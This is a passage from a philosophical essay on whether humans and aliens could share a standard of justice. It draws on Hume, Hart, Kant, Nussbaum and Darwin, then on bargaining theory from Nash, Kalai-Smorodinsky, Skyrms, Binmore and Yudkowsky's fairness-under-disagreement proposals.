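Whether these conditions hold between humans and aliens depends on both species. Aliens who lived on starlight and never landed would not compete with Ruth for anything, however scarce food was on Earth. Hume also thought that justice spreads as people have more to do with one another, first within families, then within societies, then between them. He considered the obligations between nations real but weaker than those between individuals, because nations can survive without dealing with each other. The same would be true of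 two species on different planets until they began to trade or fight.

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart instead imagined that people had impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, and made all their food from the air. The rules in his minimum that restrain violence and protect crops would then be unnecessary. He later pointed out in *The Concept of Law* that shells make some real animals almost immune to attack by their own species.

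The shelled creatures could still have some use for justice, since they might break promises to one another or all want the same sunny rock. But even promises depend on physical facts. Hart remarks that our whole moral and legal life relies on bodies changing slowly enough for us to recognize each other. If Omar and Ruth changed shape every few minutes, the owner of the workshop might not know whom to pay.

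None of this requires the word "justice" to change its meaning. Hume compares the laws of different countries to houses, which vary in shape but all have roofs and walls because they serve similar purposes. Creatures that rain couldn't harm might build without roofs and still be building houses. Similarly, a species with different needs could have very different rules of justice.

### Creatures too weak to resist

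If the aliens had shells and Ruth didn't, they could hurt her and she couldn't hurt them. Only she would need a rule against violence. Hume discusses a similar case in which humans are the stronger side. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He says "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not, and they could have no rights or property.

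The difference matters if one of these creatures plants a garden and a human wants it. A humane person might let the creature keep the garden, and would at least avoid hurting the creature. But if he took the garden, he would not be stealing, so the creature could plead with him but could not rightly accuse him of theft. Hume thinks humans plainly stand in this relation to animals.

Hume gives two reasons why justice would not bind the strong in their dealings with much weaker creatures. Society requires a degree of equality, and here there is only command and obedience. Rules restraining the strong would also be useless, he argues, because their power is so secure that using it causes no inconvenience. That can only mean no inconvenience to the strong. A rule against taking gardens would be very useful to a weak creature that loses its garden. If justice comes from usefulness to the public,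 Hume needs a reason to leave weak creatures out of the public, and their weakness alone doesn't seem to be a good one.

His own examples make the position look worse. He says that the great superiority of "civilized Europeans" over the Indians tempted them to imagine that they stood in this relation to the Indians, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even humanity. His wording suggests he thought the Europeans were mistaken. But if they were mistaken only about how well the Indians could resist, better weapons would have made their belief true. He also says that men, if they united, would be strong enough in every country to keep women in slavery, but women's charm commonly breaks up the alliance. A woman's right to property should not depend on whether women can charm men.

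In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues more broadly that theories presenting justice as an arrangement among rough equals for mutual advantage have trouble including people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and animals. She thinks such theories confuse who chooses the principles with whom the principles protect. A person who cannot negotiate can still have claims against those who do. In her view, cruelty to an animal shows a lack of compassion and also wrongs the animal, which is entitled to a chance to flourish as the kind of creature it is. What justice requires would still depend on the creature, but on its needs rather than its power.

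A defender of Hume could reply that humane treatment might give the weak everything Nussbaum wants for them, and it might, as long as the strong feel humane. But suppose one slave owner frees his slaves out of kindness and another because he accepts that they were always entitled to freedom. Both groups end up free, but only the second owner admits that his slaves could rightly have demanded freedom years earlier.

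If the aliens were far stronger than humans, Hume's account would put Ruth in the creature's position. She might be worse off than the creature, because Hume traces the laws of humanity to a sentiment he finds in human beings, which the aliens might lack.

English speakers often call slavery unjust without asking whether the slaves could have rebelled. This suggests that rough equality of power belongs to Hume's conception of justice and not to the concept he shares with other people. Scarcity is more plausibly part of the shared concept, since it is hard to see how anyone could take an unfair share of something unlimited. Equality of power may still help explain why strong people accept rules of justice. Hart says that if some people were vastly more powerful than the rest, the weak would have to submit to them on the best terms they could get. People could predict this and still think the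 terms unjust.

### Kant's law for all rational beings

Kant rejected the idea that obligations depend on what human beings are like. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that a moral law must hold with absolute necessity, so the command not to lie applies to all rational beings and not only to humans. He also holds that every rational being exists as an end in itself, not merely as a means for others to use. Hume's weak creatures are rational, so Kant would say that we owe them respect however helpless they are. (Animals that can't reason don't get this protection, so Kant's view doesn't cover everyone Nussbaum wants to protect.)

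Smith's later argument from agency also covers every reflective agent, but it is based on what makes agents secure. Kant asks whether a rational being could will its own rule as a law for everyone, and two of his examples work differently when that being isn't human.

In one of Kant's examples, a man who needs money borrows it with a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. Kant objects, as he does in the case of the deposit that nobody can prove, that the practice would collapse if everyone did this. That reasoning applies to any species that makes promises and learns from experience, whatever its body is like, so humans and aliens would do wrong if they cheated each other with false treaties.

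In the other example, a prosperous man decides never to help anyone. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everyone did the same, but says the man can't will it, because he may someday need help himself. An alien who fed on air and couldn't be injured might never need help. Kant could answer that a being with needs can't be certain of meeting all of them alone, but a sufficiently secure alien might accept that risk. The claim that rational beings are ends in themselves gives the alien a better reason to help Ruth, because it depends on her being rational rather than on what the alien might need later.

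A law that binds every rational being may also have no cases to apply to in some places. Kant imagined rational beings on another planet who could think only aloud. Cohen (2008) writes in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology* that Kant believed they couldn't live in peace unless they were as pure as angels, because they would all hear what the others thought of them. Cohen suggests that they might adapt their manners, so that telling someone he was ugly wouldn't count as rude. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Cohen quotes, observes that their moral relations would be quite different, since they could hardly ever deceive one another deliberately.

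The law against lying would bind these beings but would almost never come up. In practice, they are much like Hart's shelled creatures, who need no rules against violence. The difference would appear if one of them learned to hide a thought and tell a lie. Kant would already have an objection, while Hume's would depend on the harm that lying did to their society.

Reason seems to settle much less about property. Hume imagines a creature that has reason but knows nothing about human nature, trying to work out the best rules for humans. Its most obvious idea would be to give the most property to the most virtuous. Hume thinks this would destroy any human society, because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates their own. Beings who thought aloud might be just as conceited, but their merit would be easier to see, so the rule could be less disastrous for them than for us. A lawmaker would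 therefore have to know which species the laws were for.

Kant accepts some of this. He says that we need anthropology, the study of human beings, to apply morality to humans, and he compares pure and applied morality to pure and applied mathematics. But even complete knowledge of both species might not be enough to choose a rule. Suppose 100 humans and 100 aliens settle on a dry planet where a spring supplies 22,000 liters of water a day. To live comfortably, each human needs 30 liters a day and each alien needs 300, so the settlers are 11,000 liters short every day.

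| Rule | Each human gets | Each alien gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 110 liters | 110 liters |
| In proportion to need | 20 liters | 200 liters |
| Smallest needs first | 30 liters | 190 liters |

Equal shares would give the humans far more than they could use. The other two rules are both reasonable. Switching from the second rule to the third takes 10 liters from each alien and gives 10 to each human. That is a third of what a human needs but only a thirtieth of what an alien needs, so the humans might think the change obviously fair. The aliens might reply that they are already 100 liters short, while the humans are only 10 short.

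Kant's principles would forbid either species from poisoning the other or getting its water by fraud. Both rules for sharing the spring seem to pass his test, since everyone could follow either one without deceiving anybody or using anybody merely as a means. Kant's view therefore gives humans and aliens obligations to each other, but leaves much of the dispute over the water unresolved.

### Darwin's bees

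Humans and aliens might also have opposed values. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin denied that any social animal with our intelligence would acquire exactly our moral sense. Animals find very different things beautiful, he said, and they might likewise have a sense of right and wrong that led them to behave very differently. He wrote that if people grew up in precisely the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

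According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for making the brutal behavior of bees moral. But Darwin's passage predicts what people raised like hive bees would think about killing their relatives. Kant could accept that prediction and still say that the killings were wrong.

A human visitor who objected to the killings would probably say that the brothers had done nothing to deserve death. Whether an intelligent bee would be disagreeing with him about justice depends on her reasons. T. H. Huxley wrote in *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays* that in the hive "each bee has its duty and none has any rights". If the bee sees things this way, she cares about the hive and her brother is a burden on it. She has no opinion about what he deserves, and she has never considered whether anyone has the kind of claim to live that the visitor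 thinks her brother has.

She might have other reasons. If she said that her brother had eaten all summer without working, she would be using one of Perelman's formulas, "to each according to works." The visitor could reply that death is too severe a penalty for idleness, and they would be arguing about justice. If she said that there wasn't enough honey for the winter, the hive would be like Hume's starving city, and the visitor might agree that ordinary rules no longer applied.

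The visitor could find out which reason mattered by changing the situation. If the bees spared a brother who had worked hard, they would seem to care about what he deserved. If they spared all their brothers whenever honey was plentiful, they were probably killing out of necessity. If they killed their brothers even then and called it sacred, it would be hard to see both sides as arguing about fair treatment.

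### The Babyeaters

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), which he wrote partly to illustrate some points about metaethics, gives a more elaborate case. In its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the crew of a human starship meets a species that has far more children than it raises and eats most of them, although the children are conscious and suffer. The species once punished parents who hid a child or were even a little easier on their own children than on others'. The Babyeaters now travel between the stars, but they still eat their children and consider this central to being good. The science-fiction writer Peter Watts, in *In Praise of Baby-Eating*, calls their civilization "undeniably moral" and notes how hard the crew finds it to explain why eating babies is wrong.

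Part of the Babyeaters' morality looks like justice. A Babyeater who hides his own child while his neighbors give up theirs is taking advantage of them, like a politician who votes for conscription and then gets his son excused. A human could agree that the Babyeater is being unfair to the other parents and still be very glad that he saved his child.

The humans and the Babyeaters disagree about the practice itself. If the Babyeaters ate their children only as a fair way of sharing a terrible loss when food was short, we would expect them to have stopped once they had better ways to limit their numbers. They didn't, so they seem to value the eating for its own sake. The Babyeaters see the conflict as being about what is good, but most humans think it is also about justice because they think the children have a claim not to be eaten.

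Hume's account makes it difficult for the humans to say this. The children are too weak to resist, like the creatures he imagined, so he would have to call the practice cruel instead of unjust. If the children are rational, Kant could say that it violates what they are owed. Nussbaum can say that it wrongs them whether or not they are rational. Her view also has a difficulty, because a Babyeater child usually lives only a short time before being eaten. She can reply that what a creature needs to flourish isn't the same as what usually happens to its kind.

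Even on Hume's account, justice could hold between the adults of the two species. Both have starships, each can seriously harm the other, and they may want the same planets. The humans might therefore owe it to the Babyeaters to keep a treaty, while believing that the treaty abandoned millions of children to people who had no right to kill them.

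## Could bargaining give humans and aliens a common standard of fairness?

The humans and the Babyeaters might both do better by dividing the empty planets by treaty than by fighting over them, but they would first have to agree on the terms. There are many ways to divide planets, and the two species have no common idea of what is fair. Still, human and alien mathematicians would presumably agree about which numbers are prime, so perhaps two perfect reasoners with nothing else in common would also discover the same rule for dividing what they gain by cooperating.

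### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed a rule of this kind for two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining, know each other's preferences, and can cooperate in more than one way. He measured what each person gets from an agreement by its *utility*, a number that represents the person's preferences, including preferences among gambles. If someone doesn't care whether she gets 50 units for certain or an even chance of 100 or nothing, then 50 units has half the utility of 100. The scale of the numbers is arbitrary, like the choice between meters and centimeters.

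Nash set the utility of having no agreement at zero and required a solution to meet four conditions, or axioms:

1. *Efficiency.* No other available agreement is better for both people.
2. *Symmetry.* If their positions are exactly alike, they get the same utility. Nash took this to express their equal bargaining skill.
3. *Independence of scale.* Measuring one person's utility in different units doesn't change the agreement.
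4. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If they would choose an agreement from a long list, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still includes it.

He proved that the only rule that meets all four is to choose the agreement with the largest product of the two utilities.

Suppose a human and an alien can share 100 units of a good, but neither gets any unless they agree on a split. The human's utility equals her share. The alien's utility equals the square root of its share, so the alien dislikes risk and would accept 25 units for certain in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. If the human gets *x* units, the product of their utilities is *x*√(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is about 66.7. Starting from equal shares, moving one unit to the human raises her utility by 2% and lowers the alien's by only about 1%, so the product goes up. Further moves raise it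 until she has two thirds of the units, where another unit would raise her utility and lower the alien's by the same 1.5%.

Nash's proof relies on the freedom to choose scales. We can scale both utilities so that this agreement gives each party 1, and then no available agreement gives them more than 2 in total. Next we add imaginary agreements, none totaling more than 2, until the two parties' positions are identical. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution to this larger problem is 1 each. The real problem has fewer possible agreements but still includes this one, so by the fourth axiom it has the same solution.

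The alien gets only a third of the units because it is less willing to gamble. This is plausible as a prediction, since a party more afraid of ending up with nothing will probably concede more. It is harder to see why the alien *ought* to get less. Nash wrote of "fair bargains", but he described his solution as the amount of satisfaction each person should expect to get.

### A second solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that replacing Nash's fourth axiom with *monotonicity* also leads to exactly one solution. Monotonicity requires that the alien not end up worse off when new agreements let it get at least as much as before, whatever the human asks for. The resulting rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for, which is a utility of 100 for the human and 10 for the alien. The human gets 61.8 units,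 for a utility of 61.8, and the alien gets 38.2 units, for a utility of 6.18, so each receives 61.8% of its maximum.

Each rule has results that a supporter of the other could object to. Suppose the human can store no more than 66.7 units. Nash's rule still gives her 66.7, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule now gives her only about 48, because the most she could get has fallen. She could reasonably object that she has lost nearly 14 units because she can no longer receive amounts that neither rule would have given her.

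The opposite complaint arises in another case where each party's utility can range from 0 to 100. The best agreements give them 75 each, or give one party 100 and the other 0, and they can also hold lotteries among these. Nash's rule gives them 75 each. Then a new option appears that would give the human 100 and the alien 70. Whatever utility the human gets, the alien can now get at least as much as before, yet Nash's rule selects the new option and the alien drops from 75 to 70. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule would use a lottery to raise both to about 77.

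Nobody can combine the advantages of both rules. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* (2014) explains that, among rules that meet the first three conditions, only Nash's satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity. So two perfect reasoners could check both proofs, find no mistakes, and still not know how to divide the 100 units, because they would also have to agree on the axioms. The human gets nearly 5 units more under Nash's rule, so she has a motive to find its axioms convincing. The alien would do better under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, and better still if the two ignored utility and took 50 units each.

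Economists have also tried to derive a solution by describing the negotiation move by move. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analyzed bargainers who take turns making offers and dislike delay, and found that if they are rational, they would reach only one outcome. In some versions, this outcome is very close to Nash's solution, which lends that solution support. But the outcome depends on how patient each side is, and a species that lived for ten thousand years might be much more patient than humans.

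### How equal division might evolve

Even if logic doesn't select a rule, trial and error might have led both species to the same one. The philosopher Brian Skyrms has studied how this could happen. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, simulated a game in which two players divide ten dimes. Each demands some number of dimes, and they get what they demanded if the total is no more than ten. Otherwise they get nothing. The players don't reason about the game. Each makes the same demand of everyone, and demands that earn more than average become more common in the next generation, as they would if people imitated success. The simulation began with 100,000 randomly chosen populations:

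| Where the population ended up | Share of starting populations |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62.2% |
| Some demand 4, the rest 6 | 27.5% |
| Some demand 3, the rest 7 | 8.8% |
| More unequal mixtures | 1.5% |

When the players divided other numbers of coins, between 57% and 63% of populations reached equal division.

A population that reaches one of the mixtures gets stuck there. In the most common one, two thirds of the players demand 4 dimes and one third demand 6, and everyone averages 4. They would each get 5 if they all demanded 5, but a single newcomer who demands 5 gets nothing when he meets a player who demands 6, so he averages only 3.3 and nobody imitates him.

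Populations can escape if players tend to meet others who make the same demand. Suppose one meeting in five is always between players who make the same demand, and the rest are random. Players who demand 6 now meet each other more often and get nothing when they do, so they can make up only a sixth of the population. A newcomer who demands 5 sometimes meets others like himself and averages 4.3 dimes, while everyone else still averages 4, so his demand spreads.

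Bargaining with neighbors can have the same effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each bargained with its eight nearest neighbors and then copied the most successful one. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of trials, after about 16 generations on average. When players instead got eight random partners each generation, it took over in only about 70% of trials.

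Justin D'Arms and colleagues objected that Skyrms's earlier work depended heavily on players meeting others who make the same demand. This might not happen, since someone who demands 6 would much rather meet people who demand 4 than people like himself. Alexander replied in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* with another model of players arranged in space. In a newer model, from Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, players learn from experience, and some are selfish while others are averse to inequality. The inequality-averse players end up with more goods on average and replace the selfish ones.

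Nothing in these models is specific to human biology. If aliens also share things in pairs, deal mostly with neighbors and copy whoever does well, they could easily have come to favor equal division. This is probably the best reason to expect humans and aliens to have some standard of fairness in common. But it is a standard for what Alexander and Skyrms call the easiest case, where neither side is especially needy or entitled. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* criticizes most evolutionary models for treating fairness as equality. It argues that rewards can become unequal but proportionate when individuals can choose their partners, which two species alone on a dry planet cannot do.

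Dealings between species also create a trap that the simulations didn't include. Suppose humans demand 5 from other humans and only 4 from aliens, while aliens demand 5 from one another and 6 from humans. Every meeting ends in a deal, and nobody can gain by changing their demand. A human who demanded 5 from an alien would get nothing, and an alien who demanded 5 from a human would lose a dime. So each species could treat its own members as equals and have a stable, unequal arrangement with the other. Pairing like with like wouldn't prevent this, because the unequal splits occur only when a human meets an alien.

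### Comparing one party's gains with another's

The economist Ken Binmore thinks that human fairness norms depend on our evolutionary history, which aliens would not share. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007) traces these norms to food sharing, which protects animals from hunger. A society can share in many stable and efficient ways, just as drivers can all keep left or all keep right. In Binmore's view, fairness norms evolved because they let people settle on one of these ways without a fight.

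According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Binmore thinks that when people judge what is fair, they implicitly work out what they would agree to if their identities were going to be reassigned at random afterwards. This resembles Rawls's thought experiment, the *original position*. To use it, Ruth has to compare being Ruth with 600 euros and being Omar with 400. Besides knowing what each of them prefers, she needs a common scale for his gains and hers, and they will agree about what is fair only if Omar uses much the same scale.

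Binmore thinks people in the same society use similar scales because they have a common biological and cultural history. Humans and aliens have no such history. In their dispute over the spring, the humans compared losses as fractions of what each creature needs, while the aliens compared them in liters. Without a common scale, neither side can prove its way of comparing the losses is right.

Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule don't require such comparisons. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, contrasts them with two rules that do: the egalitarian rule, which equalizes gains in utility, and the utilitarian rule, which maximizes their total. In the example of the 100 units, we can multiply the alien's utility by ten without changing anything about its preferences, and compare the results:

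| Rule | Human's share on the original scale | Human's share if we multiply the alien's utility by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Equal units | 50 | 50 |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Nash | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Egalitarian | 9.5 | 61.8 |
| Utilitarian | 99.75 | 75 |

The rules that don't compare utilities are easier to use with aliens, but they ignore how much is at stake for each side. Suppose every liter of water matters enormously to the aliens and hardly at all to the humans, and neither species minds risk. If neither gets any water unless they agree, Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both give each species half. Few people who think need is relevant to justice would be satisfied with this.

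Binmore doesn't think that human norms are correct in any deeper sense. He remarks that vampire bats have their own way of sharing, and that if we had evolved differently, we wouldn't think of our present norms as special. Skyrms's models suggest that equal division between equals may be less accidental than this implies. But the models don't give a scale for comparing the needs of beings who aren't alike.

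### Dealing with someone who disagrees about fairness

Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) is about parties who can't agree on a standard. He assumes each already has one, which he calls "magical" because he doesn't explain how to find it. If each refuses anything less than what it considers its fair share, even a slight disagreement leaves them both with nothing. If one accepts anything better than nothing, the other has a reason to offer almost nothing. His principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain you consider fair.

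For example, a human might think a fair agreement would give each of them 12 units of utility, while the alien thinks it would give the human 11 and the alien 13. If they don't agree, they get 8 each. The human shouldn't accept the alien's proposal, because the alien would then profit from having a standard that favors it. But she can accept 10 for herself and 11 for the alien. Both do better than 8, and the alien gets less than the 12 she thought was fair.

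Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, describes a version of this principle for the ultimatum game, in which the responder's answer depends partly on chance. Suppose the alien proposes how to divide 10 units and the human considers 5 fair. If it offers her 4, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6. The alien would keep 6 units if she accepted, so on average it gets just under 5/6 × 6, or 5 units, which it could have had for certain by offering her 5. For lower offers, she divides 5 by what the alien would keep and accepts with a slightly smaller probability than that:

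| Alien's offer | Alien would keep | Human accepts with probability | Human's average | Alien's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | just under 83% | about 3.3 | just under 5 |
| 3 | 7 | just under 71% | about 2.1 | just under 5 |
| 2 | 8 | just under 63% | about 1.2 | just under 5 |
| 1 | 9 | just under 56% | about 0.6 | just under 5 |

The human doesn't need to know whether the alien is greedy or sincerely believes that it deserves 6. *Probabilistic Negotiation* emphasizes that the rule isn't retaliation. The unfair offer could be an honest mistake, so she only removes the profit from making it and doesn't try to destroy everything the alien might gain. Yudkowsky notes that real people refuse low offers more often than the rule would.

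Honest disagreement is still wasteful. If the alien always offers 4, the two fail to agree a little more than one time in six and lose nearly 2 of the 10 units on average. Both therefore have a reason to look for a standard the other is likely to have reached too. Yudkowsky calls it the "Galactic Schelling Point", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out. Equal division stands out when two parties are in the same position. When their positions differ, as in the earlier example, 50, 61.8 and 66.7 may each stand out to someone.

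The human's refusals may seem irrational, because once the alien has offered her 4 units, she gets nothing if she refuses. Yudkowsky answers that if others can predict how she decides, a policy of refusing bad offers gets her better ones. His argument assumes that the players understand how each other decides. Humans and aliens who had just met couldn't predict each other's decisions, though they might learn to after many negotiations. Yudkowsky also acknowledges that nobody had derived the rule from a formal theory.

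One reader of the 2013 proposal objected that nobody can compare the utilities of two agents, but added that this causes little trouble in practice because we are all human and want similar enough things. The acceptance rule avoids the comparison and doesn't require the human to share the alien's values, but she must still know how much the alien prefers 6 units to 5. If its utility is the square root of its share, it values 6 units about 10% more than 5, so she can safely accept an offer of 4 up to 91% of the time. If it loves gambling and its utility is the square of its share, it values 6 units 44% more than 5. She then has to accept less than 69% of the time, because at 83% the alien would profit by asking for more.

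### Justice or a truce?

Suppose the two species settle on a division of the planets in this way and keep to it for centuries. Rawls would have had reason to call this a truce. In *Political Liberalism* he used *modus vivendi* for an arrangement like a treaty between two states that are each ready to pursue their own goals at the other's expense if conditions change. In *A Theory of Justice* he denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice.

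Bargaining solutions depend on what each side could get without an agreement. Suppose the aliens seize 40 of 100 identical planets before the talks begin, and can keep them if the talks fail. If each planet is worth the same to its owner, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both give the aliens those 40 and split the other 60 equally, so the aliens end up with 70. The result is the same whether they took the first 40 by force or were born on them, though most people would think this matters a great deal to whether the division was just.

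A bargain also covers only the interests the bargainers bring to it, so even the most stable treaty might do nothing for the Babyeater children.

But Hume thought that human rules of property began in much the same way. He compared them to two men rowing a boat, who pull together because it suits them both, without having promised each other anything. If he was right, a rule can begin in mutual advantage and still be a rule of justice; otherwise no rule of property would be one. Binmore could add that human fairness norms are also devices for choosing among stable arrangements, so if we count them as justice, it would be odd to call the same sort of device a mere truce when humans and aliens use it.

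This is a good reply to an objection about origins, but Hume also thought that people come to approve of justice and to condemn violations that don't affect them. The two species' attitude toward the treaty once they have it is therefore what matters. The treaty's stability alone is poor evidence of that attitude, because Yudkowsky's rule is supposed to work just as well with a greedy alien as with a sincere one.

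A change in circumstances would provide better evidence. If the aliens developed weapons that the humans couldn't match and immediately demanded 90 planets, they had only been observing a truce. But if they kept to the old division, and punished one of their own for cheating a human who would never have found out, they would be treating the humans' share as something the humans were due. That is close to what Justinian meant by justice, even if the negotiators who first agreed on the number weren't thinking of it that way.
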